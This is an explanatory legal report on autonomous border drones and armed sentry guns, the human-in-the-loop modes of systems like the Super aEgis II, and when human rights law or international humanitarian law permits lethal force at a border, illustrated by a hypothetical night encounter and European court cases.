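# Autonomous border-surveillance drones and the rules on when they may use lethal force

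## What border drones and armed sentry systems do today

Border drones are uncrewed aircraft that patrol a border, normally with cameras and no weapon. Guards use them to find people between the official crossings. Armed sentry systems connect sensors to a weapon to guard a line or a zone, and the weapon may be mounted on a fixed tower, a vehicle or a drone. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

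When a state kills someone at its border, two bodies of law may apply. Human rights law protects individuals against the state in peace and in war. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies only during such a conflict. Both place their duties on people, since a machine cannot owe a duty. How they apply therefore depends heavily on which steps the machine performs and which a person still performs.

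### From detection to a shot

The process from a first sensor reading to a shot has five steps. A radar or camera detects something that moves or gives off heat. Software tracks the object, updating its position from one moment to the next, and then classifies it with a label such as "person", "animal" or "vehicle". The system then alerts a guard. If the system has a weapon, a shot may follow.

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, already runs the first four links on its autonomous surveillance towers. According to *AI drone "first responders" could soon track migrants at US border* (Rahman, 2026), radar detects movement, the cameras automatically turn toward it, and algorithms identify a person or a vehicle. A person first becomes involved at the fourth link, when agents receive an alert, check the algorithms' identification, and make the final decision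 about what is out there.

GDIT, a subsidiary of the defence company General Dynamics, has a $71 million order for a newer model of surveillance tower. According to FedScoop's *New AI-powered surveillance towers are coming to the southern border*, these towers can detect, track and identify objects up to eight miles away in tests, and can follow hundreds of targets at once. Their software still applies only broad labels, distinguishing cars, people and animals. The company hopes that over time, with help from operators, the software will be able to determine whether a person is carrying a weapon or a large backpack, but for now an agent has to work that out from the picture.

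South Korea's defence ministry wants to cut the number of troops at guard posts near the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the strip between the two Koreas, from 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040 and replace many of them with AI surveillance (Stars and Stripes, 2026). *Usuwają tysiące żołnierzy z granicy. Ich miejsce zajmą maszyny* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, describes software that would detect movement, classify the object, compare it with earlier patterns, rate the risk and only then warn an operator. The risk rating is an additional step that would give the operator a judgement about danger along with the label "person". People would keep the most important decisions. The article also lists problems that could arise before those decisions, including false alarms, animals mistaken for humans, and weaker performance in rain, in fog or under interference.

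According to Choi (2026), South Korea already uses AI along the DMZ and in coastal areas to replace or augment human sentries, and front-line units such as the 22nd Infantry Division use it to analyse surveillance footage.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers usually describe the human role at the fifth link by a person's position relative to "the loop", the cycle of finding a target and firing at it. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each shot. With a human on the loop, the machine can fire without approval, though a person can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no person is involved in the shot.

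These positions can be settings on a single machine. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret, has all three, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's survey *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017). In the first mode, an operator types a password to unlock the gun and then gives a manual command to shoot. In the second, an operator supervises the turret and can override it. In the third, the turret runs with no one supervising it in real time. An outside observer could not tell which mode the turret was in, so claims about human control are hard to check.

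Having a human "on the loop", who can stop the gun, is also a weaker safeguard than having one "in the loop", who must approve each shot. In *The South Korean Sentry*, Velez-Green (2015) defends on-the-loop guns for some borders but concedes that an operator would probably not foresee a wrongful attack in time to prevent it. In that case, the operator could only switch the gun off to prevent further attacks.

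A drone that takes off, follows a route and lands without a pilot is often called an "autonomous drone" because it navigates autonomously. Brehm (2017), in *Defending the Boundary*, a legal study of sentry weapons for the Geneva Academy, points out that a remotely controlled armed drone can navigate or run diagnostics on its own without selecting its own targets. The study cites a definition of autonomous weapons proposed by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which is based on the "critical functions" of detecting, tracking, selecting and attacking a target without direct human intervention. An unarmed border drone may detect and track targets, and arguably do some of the selecting, but it cannot attack them.

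However, the distinction is less clear when a drone is connected to a separate weapon. Brehm describes an autonomous weapon system as sensors, algorithms and something that applies force, and notes that these parts can be far apart, so it is often unclear where the weapon begins and ends. For example, an unarmed drone might send a position to a gun on a tower. If an operator looks at the picture and fires, the drone and gun form a sentry system with a human in the loop. If the drone's label triggers the gun directly, they form an autonomous weapon system, although neither would be one by itself.

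### The armed precedents

SIPRI found only three models of robotic sentry gun in its 2017 survey, all from South Korea or Israel. Both countries began developing them for border security. The figures below for the SGR-A1 come from Velez-Green, and those for the other two come from Brehm.

| System | Stated detection range | Weapons | Reported human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGR-A1 (Samsung Techwin, South Korea) | Two miles by day, one mile by night | Light machine gun, effective to 800 m | Operator fires, according to the maker; others report an on-the-loop mode |
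| Super aEgis II (DoDaam, South Korea) | 3 km by day, 2.2 km by night | 12.7 mm machine gun, 40 mm grenade launcher or surface-to-air missiles | Operator unlocks the gun and fires; autonomous modes exist |
| Sees-Fires, also sold as Sentry Tech (Rafael, Israel) | Not stated | 5.56 or 7.62 mm machine gun, larger guns, 40 mm grenade launcher; anti-tank missiles on a newer variant | Operator verifies the target and pulls the trigger |

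According to SIPRI, when an SGR-A1 detects a person, it alerts an operator, who takes control of the gun. The operator warns the person through the gun's audio equipment, watches the reaction and decides whether to fire. At least two people, an operator and a commander, run each gun. The sensors can reportedly recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender.

Whether the SGR-A1 could also fire without the operator has long been disputed. Velez-Green thinks it could, though he says nobody can be sure. Part of his case is a 2007 remark by the head of the Samsung team, who said that the final decision about shooting "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green takes "should" to imply that the robot was able to make the decision. This is weak evidence, since an engineer might say the same about a gun with no automatic mode. His better evidence is that a report for the US Office of Naval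 Research and the roboticist Ronald Arkin both describe the gun as having an autonomous function. A Samsung spokesman denied this in 2010, saying that the robots cannot fire automatically at what they detect.

Sources disagree on where the South Korean guns stood. Velez-Green writes that the SGR-A1 was tested in the DMZ in 2010 and that several units were reportedly operational by 2015, and Brehm places the Super aEgis II there as well. SIPRI says that South Korea never fielded either gun in the DMZ because the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons in the zone. According to SIPRI, the army tried the SGR-A1 in Afghanistan and Iraq instead and had retired the model by 2017. The difference between testing a weapon and fielding it may explain part of the disagreement. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* mentions reported tests of the Super aEgis II in the DMZ,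 which would fit both accounts. Some writers may also say "the DMZ" when they mean the fortified strip beside it.

DoDaam originally designed the Super aEgis II to carry out every step without a person, and gave it a speech interface to question and warn anyone it detected. According to SIPRI, the company added the three modes after prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. No law had specifically required the buyers to do so. Brehm adds that DoDaam's engineers regarded the human step as "a temporary state". The reported buyers were mostly guarding sites such as air bases in the United Arab Emirates and an armoury in Qatar, so this is better evidence about site perimeters than about borders.

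Israel's Sees-Fires system links sensors to remotely operated weapon stations along the border with Gaza. The system prevents operators from engaging a target found by another sensor until they have verified it through the weapon station's own camera. Brehm quotes a source who said that the ultimate idea was a closed loop with no human intervention. Israel also patrols with the Guardium, a ground vehicle that follows pre-programmed routes and acquires targets automatically, though any weapon on board remains under remote control.

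South Korea is now building a successor of sorts. The Asia Business Daily's *Accelerated Restoration of Demolished GPs* describes rebuilt guard posts with no soldiers stationed there in peacetime. Radar that works through foliage will keep watch around the clock with cameras and laser scanners, and the posts will respond to enemy movement with remote-controlled 12.7 mm machine guns and 40 mm grenade launchers. The post in the army's 5th Corps is due to be completed in 2029. South Korean forces currently respond with warning broadcasts and warning shots when North Korean troops cross the Military Demarcation Line, the boundary inside the DMZ.

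### Whether a person still fires every shot

In 2017 Brehm wrote that sentry systems with autonomous capabilities were already in place but that none was selecting and attacking targets without direct human intervention. This describes practice only at that time, and the evidence for it was limited. For the Super aEgis II, Brehm and SIPRI both relied on the same 2015 BBC article, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The claim that every user kept a human in the loop came from the manufacturer.

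The 2017 statement is probably still right about borders, but this has not been established for 2026. The publicly described border programmes are consistent with it. The new Korean guns are remote-controlled, and the Korean surveillance plan leaves the main decisions to people. However, DoDaam has sold a turret with an out-of-the-loop mode, and a customer could switch modes without telling anyone. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard calls such weapons "a battlefield reality" in the war between Russia and Ukraine, but this does not show that a border sentry anywhere has killed without a human command.

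### The surveillance programmes of 2026

The newest American proposal covers the early steps of the chain, detection and tracking. In procurement records published on November 6, 2026, the Border Patrol asked companies about drones that would wait in docking stations and launch when a tower or ground sensor raised an alert. Rahman reports that the drone should be in the air within five minutes, with a goal of three. Its software would detect, identify and track "items of interest", which include people suspected of crossing illegally, vehicles and contraband. The drone would follow several of them at once, by day or night, send live video and locations to agents, then fly back and recharge. Because an alert alone could launch the drone, the first person to act might be the agent who opens the video.

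CBP has not decided to buy anything. ExecutiveGov's *CBP Seeks Drone Dock Systems for Border Patrol* (2026) describes the notice as market research; selected companies may have to demonstrate their drones at their own expense, with no promise of a contract. A demonstration could test what the drone does when it loses its radio link. Defense Daily's *Small Drones Improve Border Patrol’s Operations But Limitations Exist, DHS IG Says* reports on the existing fleet. The Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security credited small drones with quick situational awareness and lower costs, but also found technical failures, maintenance problems and ageing aircraft.

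The Border Patrol's inquiry concerns surveillance. The Coast Guard plans to buy larger MQ-9 drones, which the Pentagon also flies in a missile-capable version. Lawmakers drafting a Homeland Security spending bill added a provision barring the department from arming them with missiles, according to ExecutiveGov's *Coast Guard's First MQ-9 Drones Take Shape* (2026).

NATO's plan for its eastern flank does include strikes. The Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative would spread sensors and drones along 3,500 kilometres of border with Russia and Belarus. AI would help detect and track threats, and a shared data network would connect the drones with satellites and national systems. In August 2026, TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders* reported that human operators get the final say on whether a drone strikes. Major Ben Schiff, the US Army officer who manages the data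 network, explained that people decide what the drone does without having to fly it, because "we don't have a million pilots". This is the same split between navigation and targeting, now as official policy, though NATO could change it. The final say also means less if one operator has to exercise it over a great many drones.

In Korea, the most sensitive step, sending robots and drones into the DMZ in place of troops, is still only a proposal. The army's chief of staff, General Kim Kyu-ha, suggested it after a North Korean land mine injured three South Korean soldiers on September 21, 2026. The Korea Times' *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson* (2026) reports that the defence ministry and the United Nations Command are among the bodies studying how to do it safely. Kim worried that a machine that strays over the demarcation line could set off an incident even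 if it is unarmed.

### Shooting at drones

US forces on the Mexican border fire at drones that smugglers use to scout routes, watch agents and carry narcotics. According to Rahman, US Northern Command said on September 4 that the military had taken down more than 300 of them in 2026, including over 100 in August. Eurasia Review's *U.S. Builds Momentum Shooting Down Drones Along Southern Border* (2026) puts the number disabled at about 400 through August. The higher figure may include drones from before 2026, but neither account explains the difference.

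Eurasia Review also calls lasers decisive, though its own numbers hardly support this. The army's new laser system went into service on August 24 and had defeated 11 drones within ten days. Troops had previously relied on equipment that interferes with a drone's communications, so most of the several hundred drones were presumably jammed, not literally shot down. All these counts are small compared with the 34,682 drone flights that CBP detected within 500 metres of the border in fiscal 2025. In October 2026 the government barred unauthorised drones from the border area, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth vowed to shoot down cartel drones, according to Nagle (2026), in *Departments of Defense, Transportation, and Homeland Security Announce Southern Border Drone Ban*.

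Small drones have nobody on board, so shooting one down does not raise the question of when a state may take a life, although mistaken shots at drones do happen. A tally of 300 or 400 downed drones is therefore not evidence that anyone has authorised a border system to fire at people.

### An encounter at night

In a hypothetical case, the thermal camera of a border drone on night patrol picks up three people on foot, 300 metres from a guarded post. One of them is carrying a long object. The drone is unarmed, but it sends its pictures and the group's position to the post, where an operator controls a machine gun from a screen. The group is well within the gun's range.

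The software has labelled all three figures "person". It has no label for the object, which could be a rifle, a shovel or a walking pole. The thermal picture shows warm shapes but not faces or the colour of clothing. Nobody has fired, and nobody at the post has called out a warning yet.

In the peacetime version, the border runs between two states that are not at war with anyone. Border police staff the post. People cross at night to look for work or ask for asylum, and smugglers use the same paths.

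In the front-line version, the two states have declared war and are fighting. Soldiers hold the post, enemy troops are dug in on the far side, and some villagers have stayed in their homes between the two forces.

In the ceasefire version, the two states signed an armistice years ago but never a peace treaty, so they are formally still at war. Soldiers face each other across the line, but there has been no fighting for a long time. Patrols and the occasional defector do cross, and the standing practice at the post is to broadcast a warning first.

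## Deciding which law governs the shot

The operator at the post sees the same picture in all three versions of the encounter, but different rules may govern a shot. Law-enforcement rules, the human rights standards on force by state agents, allow killing only as a last resort against a threat to life. Conduct-of-hostilities rules, a part of IHL, govern who and what a party to an armed conflict may attack, and how. They can allow a soldier to shoot an enemy soldier who is threatening nobody at the time.

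To find out which set of rules applies, a lawyer would first ask whether there is an armed conflict, and then whether this use of force would be part of it. If the person targeted is across the border, the lawyer would also ask whether the state using force owes that person any human rights duty.

No international authority decides in advance which law applies. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) opinion paper *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024), the parties must determine for themselves which law binds them, and the ICRC makes its own assessment alongside. The state that owns the weapon is therefore usually the first to say which rules apply to it. Its view is not decisive, because the test depends on facts. The drafters of the 1949 Geneva Conventions deliberately used the term "armed conflict" as well as "war",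 since a state could always claim that it was only taking police action.

### Why law enforcement is the default

Only a minority of lawyers think that human rights law stops applying entirely in war. Gaggioli (2015) explains in *Lethal Force and Drones* that a state may suspend some rights in a public emergency but not the ban on arbitrary killing. Even during an armed conflict, the rules on hostilities cover only the fighting, so police who use a drone against a riot must still follow law-enforcement rules.

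This is why Brehm calls law enforcement the default. The rules on hostilities replace it only if there is an armed conflict and the shot is connected to that conflict. Brehm also endorses the principle that any doubt about whether a conflict exists should count in favour of peace. Human rights law still applies alongside the rules on hostilities, but a death from a lawful act of war does not count as an "arbitrary" killing.

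### When an armed conflict exists

The threshold for an armed conflict between two states is low. The Geneva Conventions apply to declared war and to any other armed conflict between states. In the *Tadić* case of 1995, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia defined such a conflict as a resort to armed force between states. The ICRC takes this to include minor skirmishes, and an attack by one side is enough even if the other never shoots back. The ICRC's 2025 Commentary on the Fourth Geneva Convention says that the force need not reach any particular intensity, and Just Security's *Technology and the ICRC’s GC IV 2025 Commentary* supports this position. In 2010, however, a committee of the International Law Association, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, concluded that even violence between states must be organised and intense to count as armed conflict.

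According to the ICRC, force used by mistake or by an official acting without authority does not start an armed conflict. Its paper also excludes the example of coast guards who meet resistance when they try to board a foreign vessel over a suspected fishing offence. The ICRC does count force used on another state's territory without that state's consent, even if the attacker says it is only fighting an armed group there.

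Violence between a state and an armed group must pass a much harder test to count as an armed conflict. The group must be organised and the violence must be sufficiently intense. Signs of organisation include a command structure, a headquarters, access to weapons and an ability to negotiate as a single party. To judge intensity, the ICRC looks at factors such as the number of clashes, the weapons used, the casualties and how many civilians have fled. No single sign is essential, and the parties' motives are irrelevant. There is no minimum duration, but the ICRC considers a single use of force extremely unlikely to be enough.

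### Whether one border shooting can start a war

Brehm argues that two states at peace are not in an armed conflict just because an autonomous gun on their border kills a foreign soldier, although the low threshold for such a conflict seems to imply that they are. On this view, an international conflict requires that a state intend to engage in hostilities against another state, which it normally expresses through orders to its agents, and the violence must follow directly from that intention. When an autonomous gun fires, no human has chosen that particular shot, so it does not follow directly from such an intention. A system that nobody specifically deployed to fight therefore cannot start a war "on its own", and human rights law continues to govern its shots.

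Brehm builds on D. Carron's 2015 doctoral thesis, which discusses landmines. Carron argues that laying a mine does not start an international conflict because it has no violent effect, and that the later explosion may not start one either, because by then the state's intention may be too remote. Brehm goes further and says that the sentry gun cannot start a conflict.

The ICRC and Brehm disagree less than it appears, since both would say that no conflict has begun if the gun mistakes a soldier for something else. The harder case is a gun that works as its commander intended. Suppose the commander sets it to fire at anyone who crosses, knowing that foreign patrols use the path. A patrol member's death would then be neither a mistake nor unauthorised. Brehm could still say that the gun was there for border control, but the commander did decide to use force against foreign soldiers, just earlier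 than usual. It seems difficult to argue that nobody intended the violence just because nobody chose when the gun would fire.

Brehm's view does not give a state more freedom to shoot, because the stricter law-enforcement rules still bind it when there is no conflict. But under that view, a soldier captured in the incident would not be a prisoner of war, because that status depends on an international conflict. The ICRC defends the low threshold as better suited to the humanitarian purpose of the Conventions.

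Brehm also accepts Carron's point that the state under fire may reasonably assume the attack was deliberate. If its government then orders an attack in return, that violence is clearly intended, and the argument about the autonomous gun is no longer a reason to say that the two states are not in a conflict.

In the encounter, a human operator fires the gun. If the operator deliberately shot a foreign soldier on government orders, Brehm's argument about missing intention would not apply.

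### Linking the shot to the conflict

Even during a war, states guard prisons, stop smugglers and police their borders. According to Brehm, the rules on hostilities govern a shot only if it has a belligerent nexus, meaning that the force must be designed to support one party to the conflict by harming another.

Whether an autonomous system's shot is linked to an armed conflict depends on why a person switched the system on. If a soldier activates it to fight the enemy, Brehm would presume the link for the shots that follow. If someone installed it to secure a power plant or a border, there is no such presumption, and law-enforcement rules continue to apply. The link can also be hard to prove from the circumstances. To decide whether crimes were connected to a war, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered whether the perpetrator was a combatant, whether the victim belonged to the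 opposing side and whether the act served a military campaign. None of these facts was conclusive by itself.

An unarmed drone can be part of a weapon for this purpose. Brehm cites a manual on air and missile warfare that classifies equipment as a "means of warfare" if an attacking platform directly relies on it for targeting data. A drone that sends a position to a gun seems to fit that description, but one that only counts people crossing a valley probably does not.

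Some lawyers would add a further condition that the state must be unable to make an arrest. Gaggioli and Robert Kolb, whom Brehm cites, would apply the rules on hostilities only if the person is a legitimate target under IHL, the level of violence is high and the state lacks enough control over the person to arrest them. Their test is whether an arrest is practically possible, even on ground the state does not hold. The ICRC's guidance on civilians who take part in hostilities also considers how far a party controls the area and the circumstances.

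This view is disputed. At a 2012 meeting convened by the ICRC, many experts thought the main criterion was the target's status, function or conduct. On their view, an enemy soldier remains a lawful target even where an arrest would be easy. The disagreement matters a great deal on a quiet border with a patrol waiting at the post, but hardly at all under heavy fire, when nobody could safely walk out to detain three people. Brehm notes that in contentious situations many lawyers recommend escalating force in steps, according to the threat the person poses.

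Some lawyers think the rules on hostilities apply to fighters wherever they go, even if they cross into a country that is not a party to the war. Gaggioli and the ICRC think those rules apply only in the territory of the warring parties, so a state that used force in the third country would have to follow law-enforcement rules.

### Human rights duties across the border

A state owes human rights duties to everyone on its own territory, including people who entered illegally. If the three people are still on the neighbour's side, whether the state owes them these duties depends on the treaty and on who is interpreting it. Human rights treaties protect people within a state's "jurisdiction", which mainly means its territory but sometimes extends further.

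The European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases under the European Convention on Human Rights, has not been consistent about whether people attacked from the air fall within the attacking state's jurisdiction. In *Banković* (2001), it held that people bombed by NATO states in Belgrade were outside those states' jurisdiction. Brehm contrasts this with *Pad v. Turkey* (2007), which concerned deaths caused by fire from Turkish helicopters near the border with Iran. In that case, the court found that Turkey had jurisdiction regardless of exactly where the victims had been.

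In *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021), the court considered the five-day war of August 2008. It held that Russia had no jurisdiction over the people affected by the active fighting, because neither side could exercise real control in a "context of chaos". Russia still had a duty to investigate deaths. The court distinguished the fighting from its earlier cases, which concerned isolated and specific acts involving an element of proximity.

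The court went further in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025). It found that Russia had exercised authority and control over the people affected by its planned attacks on Ukraine, and refused to treat those attacks as chaos. The finding covered events until September 16, 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention. The invasion was exceptional in its scale and aims, so a later court might confine the ruling to similar cases.

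A shot from a border post would probably fall within the court's jurisdiction under either judgment. A single aimed shot at someone a drone has been tracking looks like an isolated and specific act, although 300 metres may be too far to count as proximity. A permanent gun position also involves a good deal of planning. But neither judgment was about an autonomous gun, and a state using one may not know whom it is about to shoot.

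The UN Human Rights Committee monitors a different treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and applies a wider test. Its *General comment No. 36 (2018) on Article 6 of the ICCPR* (2018) extends a state's duty to people outside the territory it controls if its activities affect their right to life "in a direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) explains that this test depends on the state's power over a person's enjoyment of the right, rather than the more common requirement of power over the person.

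A gun trained on a footpath easily passes this test because the danger to people on the path is direct and foreseeable. It should not matter whether an operator or a computer fires, because the UN Human Rights Committee (2019) counts foreseeable and preventable killings as well as intentional ones. However, the Committee's general comments do not bind states the way the treaty does. The United States has maintained since 1995 that the Covenant protects only people both within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. Gaggioli reports that the State Department's legal adviser argued against this position in 2010, but the government kept it.

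Scholars disagree about whether human rights treaties cover drone strikes. Marko Milanovic, as Brehm reads him, thinks the European Court's reasoning in an earlier case from Iraq would exclude them, because the state controls neither the area nor the person. Frederik Rosén thinks long surveillance combined with a weapon ready to fire could amount to control. Brehm finds the argument from control compelling for autonomous weapons too, despite some doubt about whether a system that selects people by a general pattern has individuals under its control. Another writer whom Brehm cites points out an odd result of requiring control as well as force: soldiers who corner civilians in an alley would have to answer to a court, but a sniper who shot a civilian from a kilometre away would not.

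The state is not free to kill people across the border even if no treaty applies to them. According to Gaggioli, the ICRC and many commentators hold that customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, prohibits arbitrary killing everywhere. Whether a treaty applies still matters to the victim's family, because it often determines whether they can take the state to a human rights court.

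### The claim of an armed conflict with drug cartels

In September 2025, US forces began attacking boats in the Caribbean that they said were carrying drugs, killing people on board. The following month, the Trump administration told Congress that the United States was in a non-international armed conflict with drug cartels it had designated as terrorist organisations. If this were correct, the government could argue that some cartel members were lawful targets even when they were not threatening anyone's life.

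To meet the legal test, the government would have to show that a particular cartel was organised enough and that the violence between that cartel and the United States was intense enough. A terrorist designation is not part of the test, and a general reference to "the cartels" does not establish either point.

Some cartels may well be organised enough. Small Wars Journal's *Congress Must Rein in Drone Diplomacy for Security Cooperation Before it Backfires* (2026) describes roadblocks, arson and armed disruption across several Mexican states after the cartel leader Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, known as El Mencho, was killed in February 2026. This violence might help show a conflict between Mexico and a cartel, but the ICRC looks for intensity between the parties to the alleged conflict.

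The American case relies heavily on the harm that drugs do. In *Non-Credible Strategy No More*, a student article written before the 2025 claim, Reese argues for drone strikes on cartels in Mexico and says that their drugs kill more Americans each year than died in the Vietnam War. However, an overdose is not armed violence between two parties. Reese also mentions shootouts near the border and threats to police officers, which are more relevant but look like serious crime and fall well short of sustained fighting.

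A defender of the claim could argue that the ICRC counts violence by one side alone, provided that the other side is organised. On that reading, enough American strikes might eventually meet the intensity requirement. Brehm cites the counterargument that human rights law does not allow a government to escalate its use of force in order to create an armed conflict. Without that limit, a state could gain the more permissive rules of armed conflict by breaking the stricter human rights rules often enough.

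The administration's position on domestic law also weakens its claim. Its lawyers told Congress in 2025 that the strikes were not "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 statute that limits how long a president can fight without approval. One reason they gave was that many of the strikes came from drones launched too far away for the boats' crews to endanger American personnel. The statute has its own meaning of "hostilities", so the two positions do not flatly contradict each other, but it is odd to describe a supposedly intense conflict this way.

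Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for the strikes to stop and said that drug trafficking was a matter for law enforcement. In 2015, Gaggioli had likewise used the fight against drug cartels as an example of violence below the level of an armed conflict. These objections seem right on the publicly known facts.

In the ICRC's view, a US attack inside Mexico without Mexico's consent would begin an international armed conflict with Mexico, even if the target were a cartel. Mexico has agreed to some surveillance, but that is not consent to a strike. Small Wars Journal reported in March 2026 that the US drones near northern Mexico were unarmed and that, according to Mexican defence leaders, American aircraft had not entered Mexican airspace.

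### Classifying the three versions

The peacetime version is the simplest because there is no armed conflict, so law-enforcement rules apply. If the three people have already crossed, the state clearly owes them human rights duties. If they are still on the other side, it owes them the same duties under the UN Committee's test and probably under the European Court's. A shot across the border could complicate this, because the ICRC says that any use of force on another state's territory without consent is an international armed conflict. Taken literally, this might include a police officer's shot at a smuggler, though the coast guard example suggests that the ICRC does not mean to include ordinary policing. In any case, such a shot would have no link to hostilities, so law-enforcement rules would still apply.

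In the front-line version, the two states have declared war and are fighting, so there is an international armed conflict. Soldiers are using the gun to hold their position against the enemy, which links its use to the conflict. Conduct-of-hostilities rules would therefore govern an attack on the three people as suspected enemy soldiers. This does not make them lawful targets, because they could be villagers. If the operator knew they were villagers breaking a curfew, stopping them would be law enforcement, even during the war.

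It is harder to decide which law applies along a ceasefire line. According to the ICRC, an international conflict ends with a general close of military operations, when the peace is stable enough that fighting is not reasonably likely to resume. The absence of a peace treaty does not prove that the conflict continues. The long quiet suggests that the conflict has ended, though it may not have, since soldiers still face each other across the line.

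Law-enforcement rules should apply to this encounter whether or not the conflict has ended. If it has, nothing displaces them, and if it continues, there is no evidence that stopping these three people would be part of the fighting. The post normally broadcasts a warning, and it may be able to send a patrol to detain them. Brehm thinks there may be few cases in which the rules on hostilities clearly apply to a sentry weapon, even on a border between states that are technically at war. Lawyers who look mainly at a target's status might disagree if the operator could see that the three were enemy soldiers, but the thermal picture does not show that.

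The classification may also change while the drone is in the air. If the drone takes off in peacetime and war then breaks out, the commander has to ask again whether there is a conflict and whether this use of force would be part of it. Until the commander has decided and passed the new instructions to the operator, the post should keep to law-enforcement rules and switch off any automatic firing mode. If the change goes the other way, for instance because soldiers have gained enough control of the area to treat an incident as policing, permission to attack under the rules on hostilities should end immediately. People at the post must be able to notice such changes in time.

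Brehm discusses a proposal to program autonomous weapons to follow human rights law whenever the situation is unclear. Brehm doubts that anyone could turn a whole body of law into software, and notes that human rights law does not always protect people more than IHL does. IHL absolutely forbids direct attacks on certain people, whereas human rights law can allow lethal force against anyone if it is absolutely necessary. A post that defaults to law-enforcement rules during a war must therefore also respect IHL's prohibitions.

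## When a border drone may kill in peacetime

In peacetime, law-enforcement rules bind anyone who controls a gun at a border post, whether or not they use a drone. Most people who cross a border illegally are not threatening anyone's life, so police may stop and arrest them but not shoot them.

### Where the test comes from

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits "arbitrary" killing but does not define the word. The UN Human Rights Committee's 2018 comment on the article accepts intentional killing only if it is strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat. A threat is imminent if it is about to cause death or serious injury, so a suspicion that someone may be dangerous is not enough.

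Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows force that kills only when it is "absolutely necessary" for one of three purposes: to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or stop a lawfully detained person from escaping, or to put down a riot or insurrection. The European Court of Human Rights has read the arrest provision much more narrowly than its wording might suggest, so police may not shoot at a smuggler merely for running away.

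The most detailed rules are in the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), which a UN crime congress adopted in Havana. Under Principle 9, officers may fire at a person to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent an especially serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest a person who presents such a danger and resists or flees. They may do so only when less extreme means are insufficient. They may kill intentionally only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". An officer who fires a machine gun at someone 300 metres away can hardly claim to have intended only to wound them, so an armed sentry system would normally have to meet this stricter condition.

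Principle 10 also requires officers to identify themselves and warn clearly that they intend to shoot, leaving enough time for the person to respond. They may skip the warning if it would put someone in danger or would clearly be pointless.

The Principles are not a treaty, but the Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life* notes that lawyers widely regard many of the key rules in them as binding, and the European Court relies on them when it interprets Article 2. They also apply to soldiers who exercise police powers, so a state cannot avoid them by sending the army to the border. Under Principle 8, a public emergency does not justify an exception.

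Together, these texts set a six-part test. The state needs a law that tells officers when they may shoot, and the officers need a legitimate aim. The person must pose an imminent threat to life, and lesser means must be unable to stop it. Officers must give a warning where possible. Those who plan the operation must keep the risk of death as low as they can.

### A law that the officers actually follow

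A suitable written law does not satisfy the legal requirement if officers follow different instructions. East Germany's State Borders Act described the use of firearms as the most extreme form of force and told guards to preserve life where possible. In *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights compared this law with the guards' orders, which were to prevent every crossing and to arrest or "annihilate" anyone who tried. Guards on duty could expect a military prosecutor to investigate them if someone got across, and to be congratulated if they shot a fugitive. The court did not accept this practice as "law".

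A less extreme case occurred in Greece. The European Court of Human Rights' *When firing several times at a motorboat transporting individuals illegally towards Greece* (2024), a press release on *Alkhatib and Others v. Greece*, describes how two coastguards tried to stop a boat near the island of Pserimos in September 2014. The pilot ignored their order and collided with the patrol boat two or three times. The coastguards fired seven warning shots and then 13 shots at the engine. A bullet hit Belal Tello, one of the 14 people on board, in the head. He died in December 2015.

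Greece had had adequate regulations on coastguards' use of force since 2004. But the coastguards and the investigators referred only to confidential rules of engagement from 1992, which were less detailed and gave life less protection. The government did not explain which set of rules prevailed if the two conflicted. The court held that this uncertainty breached the state's duty to have a proper legal framework, separately from anything the two coastguards did wrong.

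A court reviewing an armed sentry system would need to examine its settings as well as the published rules. A regulation that permits fire only against an imminent threat would offer little protection if an engineer had set the gun to fire at anyone who passed a certain fence post.

A legitimate aim is usually easier to show, since states may control their borders and arrest people who break the law. But an aim that justifies an operation may not justify killing someone. In *Alkhatib*, the court accepted that the coastguards were trying to arrest the pilot but found their use of force clearly disproportionate to that aim.

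### Why crossing, running or ignoring a warning is not enough

The clearest ruling on this point is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Kakoulli v. Turkey* (2005). Early on 13 October 1996, a Turkish soldier shot and killed Petros Kakoulli, a retired Greek Cypriot fireman who had crossed the ceasefire line into northern Cyprus while collecting snails. According to the judgment, his daughter's fiancé said that Kakoulli stopped and raised his hands when the soldiers shouted, but the Turkish government said that he ignored spoken warnings and warning shots and kept running.

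The soldier's own statement was damaging enough that the court did not need to accept the family's whole account. He told investigators that he fired because he could not otherwise have caught Kakoulli, who was about 30 metres away and walking towards the border fence. The last shot came several minutes after earlier shots had wounded Kakoulli, when the soldiers could have arrested him.

Turkey argued that the border was dangerous at the time. Five weeks earlier, attackers had shot two soldiers on sentry duty in the same area, killing one. Turkey also said that Kakoulli had a bayonet and a garrotte hidden in his boots, though his family believed that soldiers had planted them. The European Court of Human Rights did not decide whether they had, because the weapons made no difference. The soldiers had seen a middle-aged man in civilian clothes with no visible gun, and a bayonet in a boot could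 not threaten them from a distance. The judges accepted that borders cause special problems for the police but said this did not give officers "carte blanche" to shoot.

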